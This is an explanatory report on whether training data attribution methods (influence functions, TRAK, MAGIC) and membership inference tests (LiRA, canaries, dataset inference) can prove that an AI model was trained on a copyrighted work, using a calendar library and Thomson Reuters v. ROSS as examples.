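Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The model is a single number $\theta$, and its loss on a data point $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives $\theta=5$.

Now remove the 9. The mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so $\theta$ really moves by $-2$.

For the estimate, the gradient of the loss at 9 is $\theta-x=5-9=-4$. The second derivative is 1 for every data point, so $H=1$. The parameter therefore moves at a rate of $-1\times(-4)=4$ as the 9 gains weight. Removing the 9 means $\epsilon=-1/3$, so the estimated change in the parameter is $-4/3$, or about $-1.33$.

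A test point at 8 has a loss of 4.5 when $\theta=5$ and 12.5 when $\theta=3$, a true rise of 8. The gradient of the loss at $\theta=5$ is $-3$, so the formula gives $I=-(-3)(1)(-4)=-12$. Multiplying by $-1/3$ gives an estimated rise of 4, which has the right sign but is half the true rise.

The estimate is too low by 4, and two errors contribute 2 each. First, the formula uses the curvature of the full data set, but removing the 9 takes away a third of that curvature, so $\theta$ moves further than the formula predicts. Using the correct move of $-2$ raises the estimate from 4 to $-3\times(-2)=6$. Second, the formula assumes the slope of the test loss stays the same as at $\theta=5$, but the loss gets steeper as $\theta$ moves away from 8, which accounts for the remaining 2.

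Both errors would almost vanish if the 9 were one of a million numbers. The true change would be the 9's distance from the mean divided by $n-1$, and the estimate would be the same distance divided by $n$. So the formula becomes less accurate as the removed share of the data grows. The example is also unusually easy for the formula because the model has one parameter, there is only one minimum, and training reaches it exactly.

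### Making the calculation affordable

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. Even with the inverse, one would still need the gradient of every training example.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer of the network separately, ignoring interactions between layers. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million parameters, so its block of the Hessian would have 256 trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates the block with two tables of 16 million entries each, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, then corrects the scale of the result. This loses most of the relationship between the inputs and the gradients. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models.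 According to Deng and colleagues, Grosse's team left out the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and used word matching to choose which training passages to score. This could exclude a passage that influenced the output without sharing its vocabulary.

TRAK instead compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This turns millions or billions of numbers into a much shorter list while roughly preserving how well any two gradients line up. The Hessian for the short lists is small enough to invert. LoGra compresses gradients more efficiently by projecting each layer's inputs and output gradients separately. Both methods lose some detail, and longer lists keep more of it but take more disk space.

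TracIn drops the Hessian and follows the training run. One training step on $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so it lowers the loss on $t$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(t)^{\top}\nabla L(z)$. TracIn adds this up over the checkpoints $\theta_k$ that the developer saved during training:

$$\sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla L(t;\theta_k)^{\top}\nabla L(z;\theta_k).$$

The sum can capture what the model learned early, when $z$ still had a large gradient. But it doesn't account for later training, which can undo the change that $z$ made or build on it.

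Datamodels compute scores from retrained models instead of from gradients. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's loss on $t$, and fit a linear formula that predicts the loss based on which examples were present. The fitted weight on $z$ is $z$'s score. This stays close to counterfactual retraining, but it takes a great many training runs, and a linear formula can't represent an effect that two examples have only in combination.

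A newer method, MAGIC, calculates the exact slope. It applies the chain rule backwards from the loss on $t$, through every training step, to the weight of each training example. This works even if training did not end at a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report that it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for each output. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to explain many outputs. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of outputs, and a few well-chosen combinations can be enough to estimate the individual scores. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

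In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reproduce the rankings of a gradient method for image generators. The small model attributes an image to training data in milliseconds and keeps most of the gradient method's accuracy.

### Checking scores against retraining

The standard accuracy test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data, often leaving out the same small percentage each time, and record each retrained model's loss on $t$. They also predict each loss by adding up the attribution scores of the examples left out. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. It is 1 if the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order and about 0 if they are no better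 than chance.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using about 233,000 Wikipedia passages. Their method, LoRIF, stores LoGra's gradients in a more compressed form.

| Method | Correlation with retraining | Storage | Time for 487 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large setting | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
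| LoGra | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small setting | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Gradient products at the final checkpoint, no Hessian | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

Correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 are useful for choosing which examples to inspect, but they leave most of the ordering unexplained. Without the Hessian, the correlation falls almost to zero. Li and colleagues also tested removing one example at a time on a smaller task, retraining 50 times for each of 50 examples to average out chance variation. LoRIF's correlation with the measured effects was 0.40.

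MAGIC does far better where researchers can run it. Ilyas and Engstrom report correlations of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning (further training) of Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, when a random 1% of the data is removed. TRAK and EK-FAC reached at most about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of data removed rose towards 20%, for the same reason that the three-number estimate fell short.

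These results don't carry over to a full training run. Lee and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC. On a run of 30,518 steps, the backward calculation grew by about 0.4% to 0.5% per step until 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth produced finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was 0.17 to 0.22, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Over stretches of 100 steps, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. A coding model would normally have read the calendar library during a much longer run.

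Scale and accuracy have therefore advanced separately. Li and colleagues attributed the outputs of Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, to 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Once they had built the index, attributing 1,000 outputs took about 14 minutes. But fine-tuning data is a small fraction of a large model's training data. Repeatedly retraining a model of that size was also infeasible, so they checked whether one extra training step on the top-ranked examples made the output more probable. LoRIF scored 0.39% on this measure and LoGra 0.18%. These results show that the ranking contains some real signal, but they don't show what the model would have done without those examples.

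Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining differently, to test whether high scores go to the right kind of example. They trained one model on data that included sentences with a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and another on the same data with those sentences removed. The training sets ran to 5.6 billion tokens. For the test cases that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten top-scoring training sentences contained the pattern or fact. The share was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" and at most 35% for facts. A simplified version of EK-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods they compared, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

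### Problems that better engineering could solve

Large neural networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss surface has flat and downward-curving directions in which $H^{-1}$ is unstable or doesn't exist. Researchers usually replace $H$ with an approximation that has no downward-curving directions, and add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to its diagonal. In the three-number example, a damping of 1 would change $H$ from 1 to 2 and halve the estimated move, from $-1.33$ to $-0.67$. Damping scales every score equally when there is only one parameter, but with billions it shrinks the estimated move much more in some directions than in others, so the choice of $\lambda$ can change the ranking.

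Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that, in practice, the repaired formula no longer approximates the effect of removing $z$ and retraining. It more closely approximates the effect of removing $z$ while keeping the model's other predictions near where they were. Deng and colleagues note that this measure can still be valuable, but an expert would be wrong to report it as "what the model would have done without the library".

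Methods that follow the training run avoid this problem but have others. Most use formulas derived for the plain training step, whereas developers nearly always use AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, rewrote one such formula to match AdamW and compared both versions with the measured effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. For GPT-2, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73. For Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate they tried, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. A higher learning rate means larger steps, which make each straight-line approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. These methods are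 therefore least reliable for examples used early in a long run.

MAGIC also needs a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights given to training examples. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard procedures do not respond this way. Researchers can often find a smooth variant before they start training. Nobody can do this for a commercial model that has already been trained, though a developer could build attribution into its next model.

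### Limits in the definition

Other problems would remain even with unlimited computing power.

Train a model twice on the same data and the results differ, because the program starts from random parameters and shuffles the examples. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any prediction $\hat f$ of the retrained model's loss $f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(f).$$

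A better method can reduce the first part, but no method can attribute the variance to data, because it comes from the randomness of training. The question "What would the model have done without the library?" therefore has at least two meanings. It can refer to the average over many new training runs without the library, or to the original run repeated with the same random choices but without the library. A court would presumably care about the second, because it concerns the developer's actual model. MAGIC estimates the second, while TRAK and datamodels are designed to estimate the average.

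The effect of the same training data can differ a lot between training runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between $-0.01$ and 0.09, even though each could predict the results of retraining within its own run. The effects of broad types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts had outsized effects in every run. A single library is much closer in size to one of those blocks than to a type of data that makes up an eighth of the training set. Evidence that one file mattered greatly in a retrained copy of the model may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the original.

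The answer also depends on which data one removes, for example one copy of the library that other developers had pasted into a thousand projects, or every copy. An influence function gives only the slope at the current data set, so its estimate of the effect of removing a large group can be badly off even if every individual score is right.

Then there is the choice of what to measure. The usual loss has an awkward property for memorized text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare it with another loss, the negative log-odds, for a token to which the model gives probability $p$:

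$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

If $p$ is 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundred times smaller than the log-odds gradient. So under the usual loss, the better a model knows a passage, the less that passage's tokens count towards its score. To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on invented facts, so that they knew which documents it had learned each answer from. In one difficult setting, gradient products found 1% of the true sources under the usual loss and 35% under log-odds. Using log-odds and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 100%.

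The log-odds version departs from the mathematical derivation because the model did not train on that loss. It probably works better because the final model has almost no gradient left on tokens it has fully learned, even though those tokens had large gradients while the model was learning them. For the calendar library, a low score from the finished model is therefore weak evidence of a small contribution, especially for code the model can recite.

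Loss can also change without changing what the model produces, as Liu and colleagues point out for image generators. They define influence by how far removing training data shifts the model's own predictions as it turns noise into the image. In code, the loss on the recurring-event function measures how likely the model is to produce one exact sequence of tokens. A model that never saw the library might assign that sequence a much lower probability because of the odd variable name, yet write a function with the same helpers and order of checks. The influence score would correctly be large, but a court comparing structure would see little difference between the two models' functions.

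### Working without the developer's files

An influence function needs the model's parameters and its training examples. TracIn needs saved checkpoints as well, and MAGIC needs enough of the original setup to replay training, including the order of the data. The programmer who maintains the calendar library has none of this. Users of most commercial models can only send prompts and read the replies.

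*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests how outsiders can calculate attribution scores without full access to a model. One option is to train a proxy model on the same data and calculate the scores on that. This worked reasonably well when the proxy belonged to the same family of architectures as the target, even if its size was different. It failed when the proxy had the wrong architecture, even if the proxy was trained to copy the target's answers. Outsiders who can query a model but don't know its architecture, as with the music generator Suno, would have to guess which architecture to use.

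The accuracy test is one likely explanation for the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that rankings do not transfer between runs. Zhang and colleagues warn that the linear datamodeling score cannot evaluate attribution for one specific checkpoint. A proxy might therefore predict how models of this kind behave on average but fail to explain the specific model that the developer sold.

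They also found that untrained networks gave informative scores on some tasks. This is useful for sorting data with little compute. It is a little worrying if the scores are used as evidence of origin, because an untrained network's gradients cannot contain anything the target model learned. Some of what looks like influence must come from similarities between the texts.

All of these experiments assume that the outsider has the training data. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption partly by pointing to disclosure laws, such as the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. But a summary does not supply the examples to score. The programmer could calculate a score for the library on an open model, but could not tell whether it was high without scores for the other code in the training data. The score would also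 be meaningless if the library was never in the training data, and without the developer's records, the programmer would first have to find out from the model's behaviour whether it was.

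## Can membership inference show that a work was used in training?

A membership test calculates a score from a model's behaviour on a work, and reports that the work was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. This is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the work, and the test should reject it only if the model's behaviour would otherwise be very unlikely. For a model $f$, a work $x$, a score $s$ and a threshold $\tau$, two rates describe how good the test is:

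$$\text{TPR}=\Pr[s(f,x)>\tau \mid \text{trained with }x],\qquad \text{FPR}=\Pr[s(f,x)>\tau \mid \text{trained without }x].$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of works used in training that the test flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unused works that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both.

Researchers often summarize a test's performance across all thresholds in one number, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member (a work in the training data) scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that this average doesn't show whether a test can identify any members with confidence. A test that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about everything else has an AUC of about 0.5005,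 even though its confident identifications are all correct. The paper recommends reporting how many members a test catches at a very low false positive rate. That measure also suits a court, which has to judge a single accusation.

### The loss test and LiRA

The simplest test flags any work on which the model's loss is low, because training lowers the loss on the training data. Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members, and it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Some images are easy for any model to classify. Likewise, a standard licence notice has a low loss in almost any model trained on code, whether or not the calendar library was in the training data.

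LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues developed, corrects for this by comparing models on the same work:

1. Draw many random training sets from data like the developer's.
2. For each set, train one model with the work and one without it. These are the reference models.
3. Record how well each reference model predicts the work, and fit one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with it and another to the rest.
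4. Score the developer's model, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

Suppose models trained with the library score 3 on average and models trained without it score 2, and that scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A score of 2.9 for the developer's model is then about five times as likely if the library was in the training data as if it was not. A score of 2.5 would be equally likely either way.

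At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the image classifier's training examples, while the loss test identified none. On a small language model, LiRA identified 1.4%, even though that model was trained for 20 passes over its data.

### How many accusations are right

Suppose a developer trained a model on 100 of 1,000 works, and a test detects 20% of the used works at a 1% false positive rate. It flags 20 of the 100 used works and 9 of the 900 unused ones, so about 69% of the 29 flagged works were used. A lawyer who hears "1% false positive rate" could easily think that 99% of the flagged works were used.

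The share also depends on how many works the developer used. If the developer had used 10 works instead of 100, the same test would produce 2 correct accusations and about 10 false ones. With 500 works, it would produce 100 correct accusations and 5 false ones.

A positive result multiplies the odds of use by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 20 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9. The programmer's odds may already be fairly high before the test, because the library is public and the developer may have said that it trained on public code. A positive result is much less convincing for an obscure work that the developer had no obvious way to get.

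*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that LiRA's positive results, otherwise nearly always correct, become substantially less reliable when works used in training make up a realistic share of the candidates and the model is trained to avoid overfitting. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank works for further investigation.

### Results on language models

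In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five methods on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training data is public and has a held-out test set, so the researchers knew which texts had been used in training. The methods adjust the loss, for example by subtracting another model's loss on the same text or by counting only the least probable tokens. None reached an AUC of 0.6 on Wikipedia, web pages, research papers or forum posts. On code from GitHub the best result was about 0.72.

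Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor results. Language models are usually trained on each text only about once, among a huge number of others. Unseen text also overlaps heavily with training text: on average, 77% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen GitHub file appeared somewhere in the training data. When the researchers kept only unseen files with little overlap, the best AUC for code on the largest model rose from 0.69 to 0.91. But this selection made the unseen files unusual, so the test may have been detecting unfamiliar code. The calendar library probably looks a lot like other calendar code, so the higher score may not apply to it.

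Some earlier studies had reported much better results by comparing texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. Duan and colleagues repeated the comparison with new Wikipedia articles, and the best AUC on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The score rose because the test was distinguishing old text from new rather than detecting which texts had been used in training. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, found that one popular method's AUC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 on different random subsets of the same data.

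Perhaps these methods were too weak because they avoided training reference models, which takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models at a time. For models trained for one pass on an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. It reached 0.80 for a model trained for ten passes.

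Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest for one model, 713 were members and 287 were not. Half of all the candidates were members, so a top score multiplied the odds of membership by only about 2.5. If a tenth of the candidates had been members, only about 22% of the top-scoring texts would have been members. Verdicts on individual texts could also flip when the researchers changed the random seed.

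A high score also did not mean that the model could reproduce the text. Hayes and colleagues estimated that extracting even the easiest of the 713 members would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. This is a problem for *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026), which proposes checking whether a model has seen the code in a student's assignment. It treats a positive result as a sign that the model has "'seen' or memorized the code", although seeing code in training and memorizing it are different findings.

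Code also makes it harder to say what a member is. Suppose another project copied the calendar library and renamed its variables, and the developer trained only on that copy. A copyright lawyer would probably say that the developer had used the library's expression, but under the usual technical definition the original isn't a member. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) tests detection methods on such clones as well as on unchanged functions. Duan and colleagues found that after they replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, their tests flagged the altered text less often than text the model had never seen. But Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag unseen examples that closely resemble a member, and described how a defendant could use this to discredit an auditor in front of a jury.

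### The model trained without the work

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. The false positive rate is how often the test would indicate that a work was used when the model was trained without it. A plaintiff can't measure this rate for a commercial model because they can't retrain the model without the work.

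The plaintiff could try to estimate the rate from texts written after the training cutoff, but these differ from earlier ones in topic and style. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike. However, they help only with works from that short period, and the developer may have collected that source years before the cutoff.

Maini and colleagues proposed comparing a published work with drafts the author never published. Zhang and colleagues answer that publishing a work changes what other people write. If J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between Harry Potter and Leo Osborne, a model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne". The calendar library has a similar problem if tutorials and forum answers quote its function names.

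This argument is convincing for commercial models, but it doesn't address how well a test would work if someone had the missing model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI had released its OLMo 2 1B model along with the data and random seed for each stage of training. The researchers reran a 50-billion-token stage, replacing 0.2% of the training slots with documents of their own. They had sorted these documents into 7,814 pairs of similar length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to include. The institute's original model served as the model trained without them.

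Training on a document once raised the probability the model assigned to each of its tokens by about 2% on average, but the effect varied a lot between documents. The table covers documents that were used once in training and that the researchers had checked for long overlaps with the earlier training data. Its last column applies the earlier calculation, assuming 100 of 1,000 works were used.

| Test against the original model | Members caught at 1% FPR | Accusations that would be right |
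|---|---|---|
| Difference in likelihood, one threshold | 3.8% | 30% |
| Standardized token by token, one threshold | 8.8% | 49% |
| Difference in likelihood, a threshold for each kind of document | 16.5% | 65% |
| Standardized, a threshold for each kind of document | 31.4% | 78% |

Only the first test was planned in advance. The others came from later exploration of the results, so their scores may be too high. Tests that used no reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the value expected by chance.

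The separate thresholds help because related training data also shifts the scores. Research papers that neither model had trained on became about 4% more likely per token in the rerun, which included other papers from the same source. Training on a paper itself added only about another 2%. Without matched papers for comparison, a plaintiff could mistake the 4% increase for evidence that a paper was used in training.

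Repetition makes detection much easier. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers several times, the test began to detect most of them, at a 1% false positive rate, somewhere between four and eight exposures. A library that a thousand projects have copied might therefore be detectable, unless the developer removed duplicates. Timing also matters, because documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. These results come from one billion-parameter model, and commercial models may behave differently.

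### Pooling works and planting strings

A plaintiff can strengthen a weak signal by combining it across many works. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference does work on language models, but only with multiple documents. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, at a 5% false positive rate. It took 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before the stage.

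This approach, called dataset inference, suits a news archive better than a software library. The owner needs comparable works that the model's developer could not have used, ideally held back at random before publication. A publisher could hold back a few articles, but a programmer can hardly leave random modules out of a library. A positive result also applies to the collection as a whole, whereas a plaintiff claiming infringement has to identify the work that the defendant copied.

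Zhang and colleagues prefer planted strings, which researchers call canaries. The programmer writes down 1,000 random strings, picks one by lottery and puts it in a comment in the library. After the model's release, the programmer measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the string had no effect on the training data, the winner is no more likely than any other string to rank near the top. With $|\mathcal{X}|$ candidates, the chance of a false accusation based on a top-$k$ rank is

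$$\text{FPR}\le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|},$$

so a place in the top ten has at most a 1% chance of arising by luck. The programmer needs no reference model and no knowledge of the rest of the training data. If other projects copied the comment along with the library, the test can detect training on their copies, which a copyright owner would probably welcome.

The main drawback is that the programmer has to plant the string before the developer collects the data, so the method can't help with models that already exist. The developer could also strip comments from code before training. And the programmer needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

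*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) suggests planting distinctive code patterns as well as phrases, and reports an overall AUC of 0.892 in 36,000 simulated trials. The simulations were calibrated to earlier research, so real models could give quite different results. Owners of prose can watermark it by slightly favouring a secret set of words, which leaves a statistical trace in a model trained on the text. Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim extraction as proof of training.

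### Access and similarity as games

In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to define what a plaintiff should have to show when claiming that a model is itself a copy of a work. They divide the evidence into access (the developer trained on the work's protected expression) and similarity (someone can reconstruct that expression from the model).

In the access game, a coin flip decides whether the developer trains on the full data $D_+$ or on $D_-$, which leaves out everything that shares protected expression with the work. The plaintiff sees the work, $D_-$ and the trained model, and must decide which dataset the developer used. An accusation of strength $(\alpha,\beta)$ is a decision rule that outputs $D_+$ with probability at least $\alpha$ when the developer used the expression and at most $\beta$ when it didn't. The developer can defend itself by proving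 that no rule with a false positive rate of at most $\beta$ can detect use of the expression with probability greater than $\alpha$.

In the reconstruction game, the developer always trains on $D_+$. The plaintiff gets the model, $D_-$ and background information about the work, such as a caption or title, and tries to rebuild the work. An accusation has strength $(\eta,\gamma)$ if the result comes within distance $\eta$ of the original with probability at least $\gamma$. The background information has to be limited, because a plaintiff who already has the full text could hand it back without using the model. A developer can again defend itself by proving an upper limit on the plaintiff's success. If a plaintiff finds a method that beats the claimed limit in either game, the developer's claim was false. Saha and colleagues call this auditability.

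One way to get such limits is differential privacy, a property of training procedures. It guarantees that adding or removing up to $N$ training examples multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\epsilon$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise. If at most $N$ training examples share the work's expression, it follows that

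$$\text{TPR}\le e^\epsilon\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

A similar formula limits reconstruction: $\gamma$ is at most $e^\epsilon\kappa+\delta$, where $\kappa$ is the best chance of guessing something close enough without the model.

Saha and colleagues tested membership inference on Llama 2 7B, a language model they fine-tuned on either 1,000 mathematics abstracts or 1,000 stories. At a 1% false positive rate, the test identified 85% of the abstracts and 83% of the stories. When the model was fine-tuned with privacy protections, the test identified between 1% and 2%. Detection rates for image models trained without these protections varied more, from 71% on Pokémon pictures to 4% on a more mixed collection.

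The reconstruction test generated ten outputs from each title or prompt, used a membership score to choose one, and compared it with the original. Abstracts were easier to reconstruct than stories, and privacy training made both harder to reconstruct.

The formula doesn't guarantee the drop in detection. The strongest privacy setting was $\epsilon=5$, and $e^5$ is about 148, so at a 1% false positive rate the limit on the true positive rate is 148%, which rules out nothing. The limit only matters at lower false positive rates. At 0.1%, for example, it is about 15%. The private language models also made 10 passes through the data, compared with 25 for the ordinary ones, so some of the drop may reflect less repetition. Even the ordinary models' training, with 25 passes over 1,000 texts, was very different from one pass over much of the internet.

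Saha and colleagues also criticize near access-freeness, an earlier proposal that limits how much more likely a model can be to produce any given output than a model that never saw the work. They construct a model that meets this limit but answers yes-or-no questions about a work's contents with a slight bias towards the truth. A plaintiff can recover the whole work by asking each question many times and taking the majority answer. In the experiments, the membership test still identified 68% to 83% of the texts when a filter based on near access-freeness was used.

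The framework clearly explains what error rates an expert should report, but it is less useful as a model of copyright law. It assumes that someone can identify every training example that shares protected expression with the work. The text distances in the experiments measure overlap in words or meaning without filtering out unprotected elements, so a reconstructed list of required field names would count as a success. Access in copyright law also requires only an opportunity to see the work, which is easier to prove than use in training.

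### Records and disclosure

The developer's files are usually better evidence than its model's behaviour. In discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, the programmer could ask for the training data, download records and internal messages, and question employees under oath. Searching the training data for the library's odd variable name might show directly whether the library was included, although it would miss copies in which someone had renamed the variable.

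In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. They expect some future defendants to be less forthcoming, but also found that membership tests became much weaker when a developer paraphrased the texts before fine-tuning on them.

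A plaintiff's complaint has to survive dismissal before the plaintiff can see the developer's records. In late August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a group of authors' claim of direct infringement. *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma* (Morgante, 2025) cites the case as an example of how hard it is to prove use when developers keep their datasets secret. Membership tests may be most useful at this stage, because a complaint only has to be plausible. A result that quadruples the odds that a work was used would not prove use at trial, but it could make the allegation more believable, especially if the developer has said that it trained on public code.

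Disclosure laws could reduce the need for membership inference. The EU's AI Act and a 2024 California law require developers to summarize their training data, but not to list every work. The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2024, would go further by letting copyright owners subpoena training records. If a developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

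Even a full admission would prove only that the developer had the library and trained on it. The assistant's recurring-event function could still have come from another calendar project in the same data, or from the published description of the file format.

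## Can attribution show that an output came from one work and not from a common source?

In a dispute over AI training data, a US judge distinguished copying from use of a shared source by reading texts side by side. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Anyone may use the opinions themselves. The startup ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions. It hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, rated as answers from "great" to "irrelevant". The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions.

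If a question resembled a headnote, the writer might have reworded the headnote. The writer might also have read only the opinion and written something similar, because both texts concern a point of law in that opinion.

The appeals opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, assessed whether ROSS's questions were copied from headnotes or drawn from the court opinions behind them. ROSS's own expert had said that the questions matching 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared the question, the headnote and the opinion for each headnote. For 2,243 of them, about 79%, the question was so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could have found independent work. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Breaking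 court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI* quotes Bibas calling this kind of resemblance "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying".

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit upheld the ruling, holding that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. This was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS did not contest on appeal that LegalEase had copied the headnotes, so the court had no reason to review the three-way comparison. ROSS's model also only returned existing passages from opinions and did not generate text. The copying that Bibas examined was in memos that people had written.

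Three days later, the nonprofit Authors Alliance objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had got merger wrong. A friend-of-the-court brief, the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), had already argued that merger rules out copyright in individual headnotes. The objection has some force because Westlaw tells its editors to be concise and generally to follow the court's language, which leaves few accurate ways to state a narrow point of law. Law360 reported a related argument from ROSS that a sentence nobody owns inside an opinion cannot become protected when an editor isolates it. But Bibas's comparison picked out headnotes whose wording differed from the opinion's, so each of those points had at least two possible wordings, the judge's and the editor's. This weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because two wordings may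 still be few enough for merger to apply.

### What the common source would have produced

Bibas counted a resemblance as evidence only if the common source did not explain it. That principle is right, but he used the opinion's wording as his baseline, which was rough. A lawyer who condenses an opinion into one question will depart from its wording, and two lawyers may depart from it in the same way without one copying the other. Questions from lawyers who had read the opinions but not the headnotes would have been a better baseline. The choice of baseline hardly mattered in *Ross*, where other evidence showed that the memo writers had worked from headnotes.

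For the calendar library, comparing the assistant's recurring-event function with the published description of the file format would show that the function isn't a copy of the description. But nearly any working function would pass that test, including one a programmer wrote independently.

According to Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training*, Bibas also used the comparison to find the headnotes and memos substantially similar, because the two tracked each other's language and not the opinion's. One comparison could settle both where the language came from and whether it was protected expression because the common source was free to use. With software, the common source may be someone else's copyrighted project. If the function came from that project, the calendar programmer would lose, but the project's programmer might have a claim.

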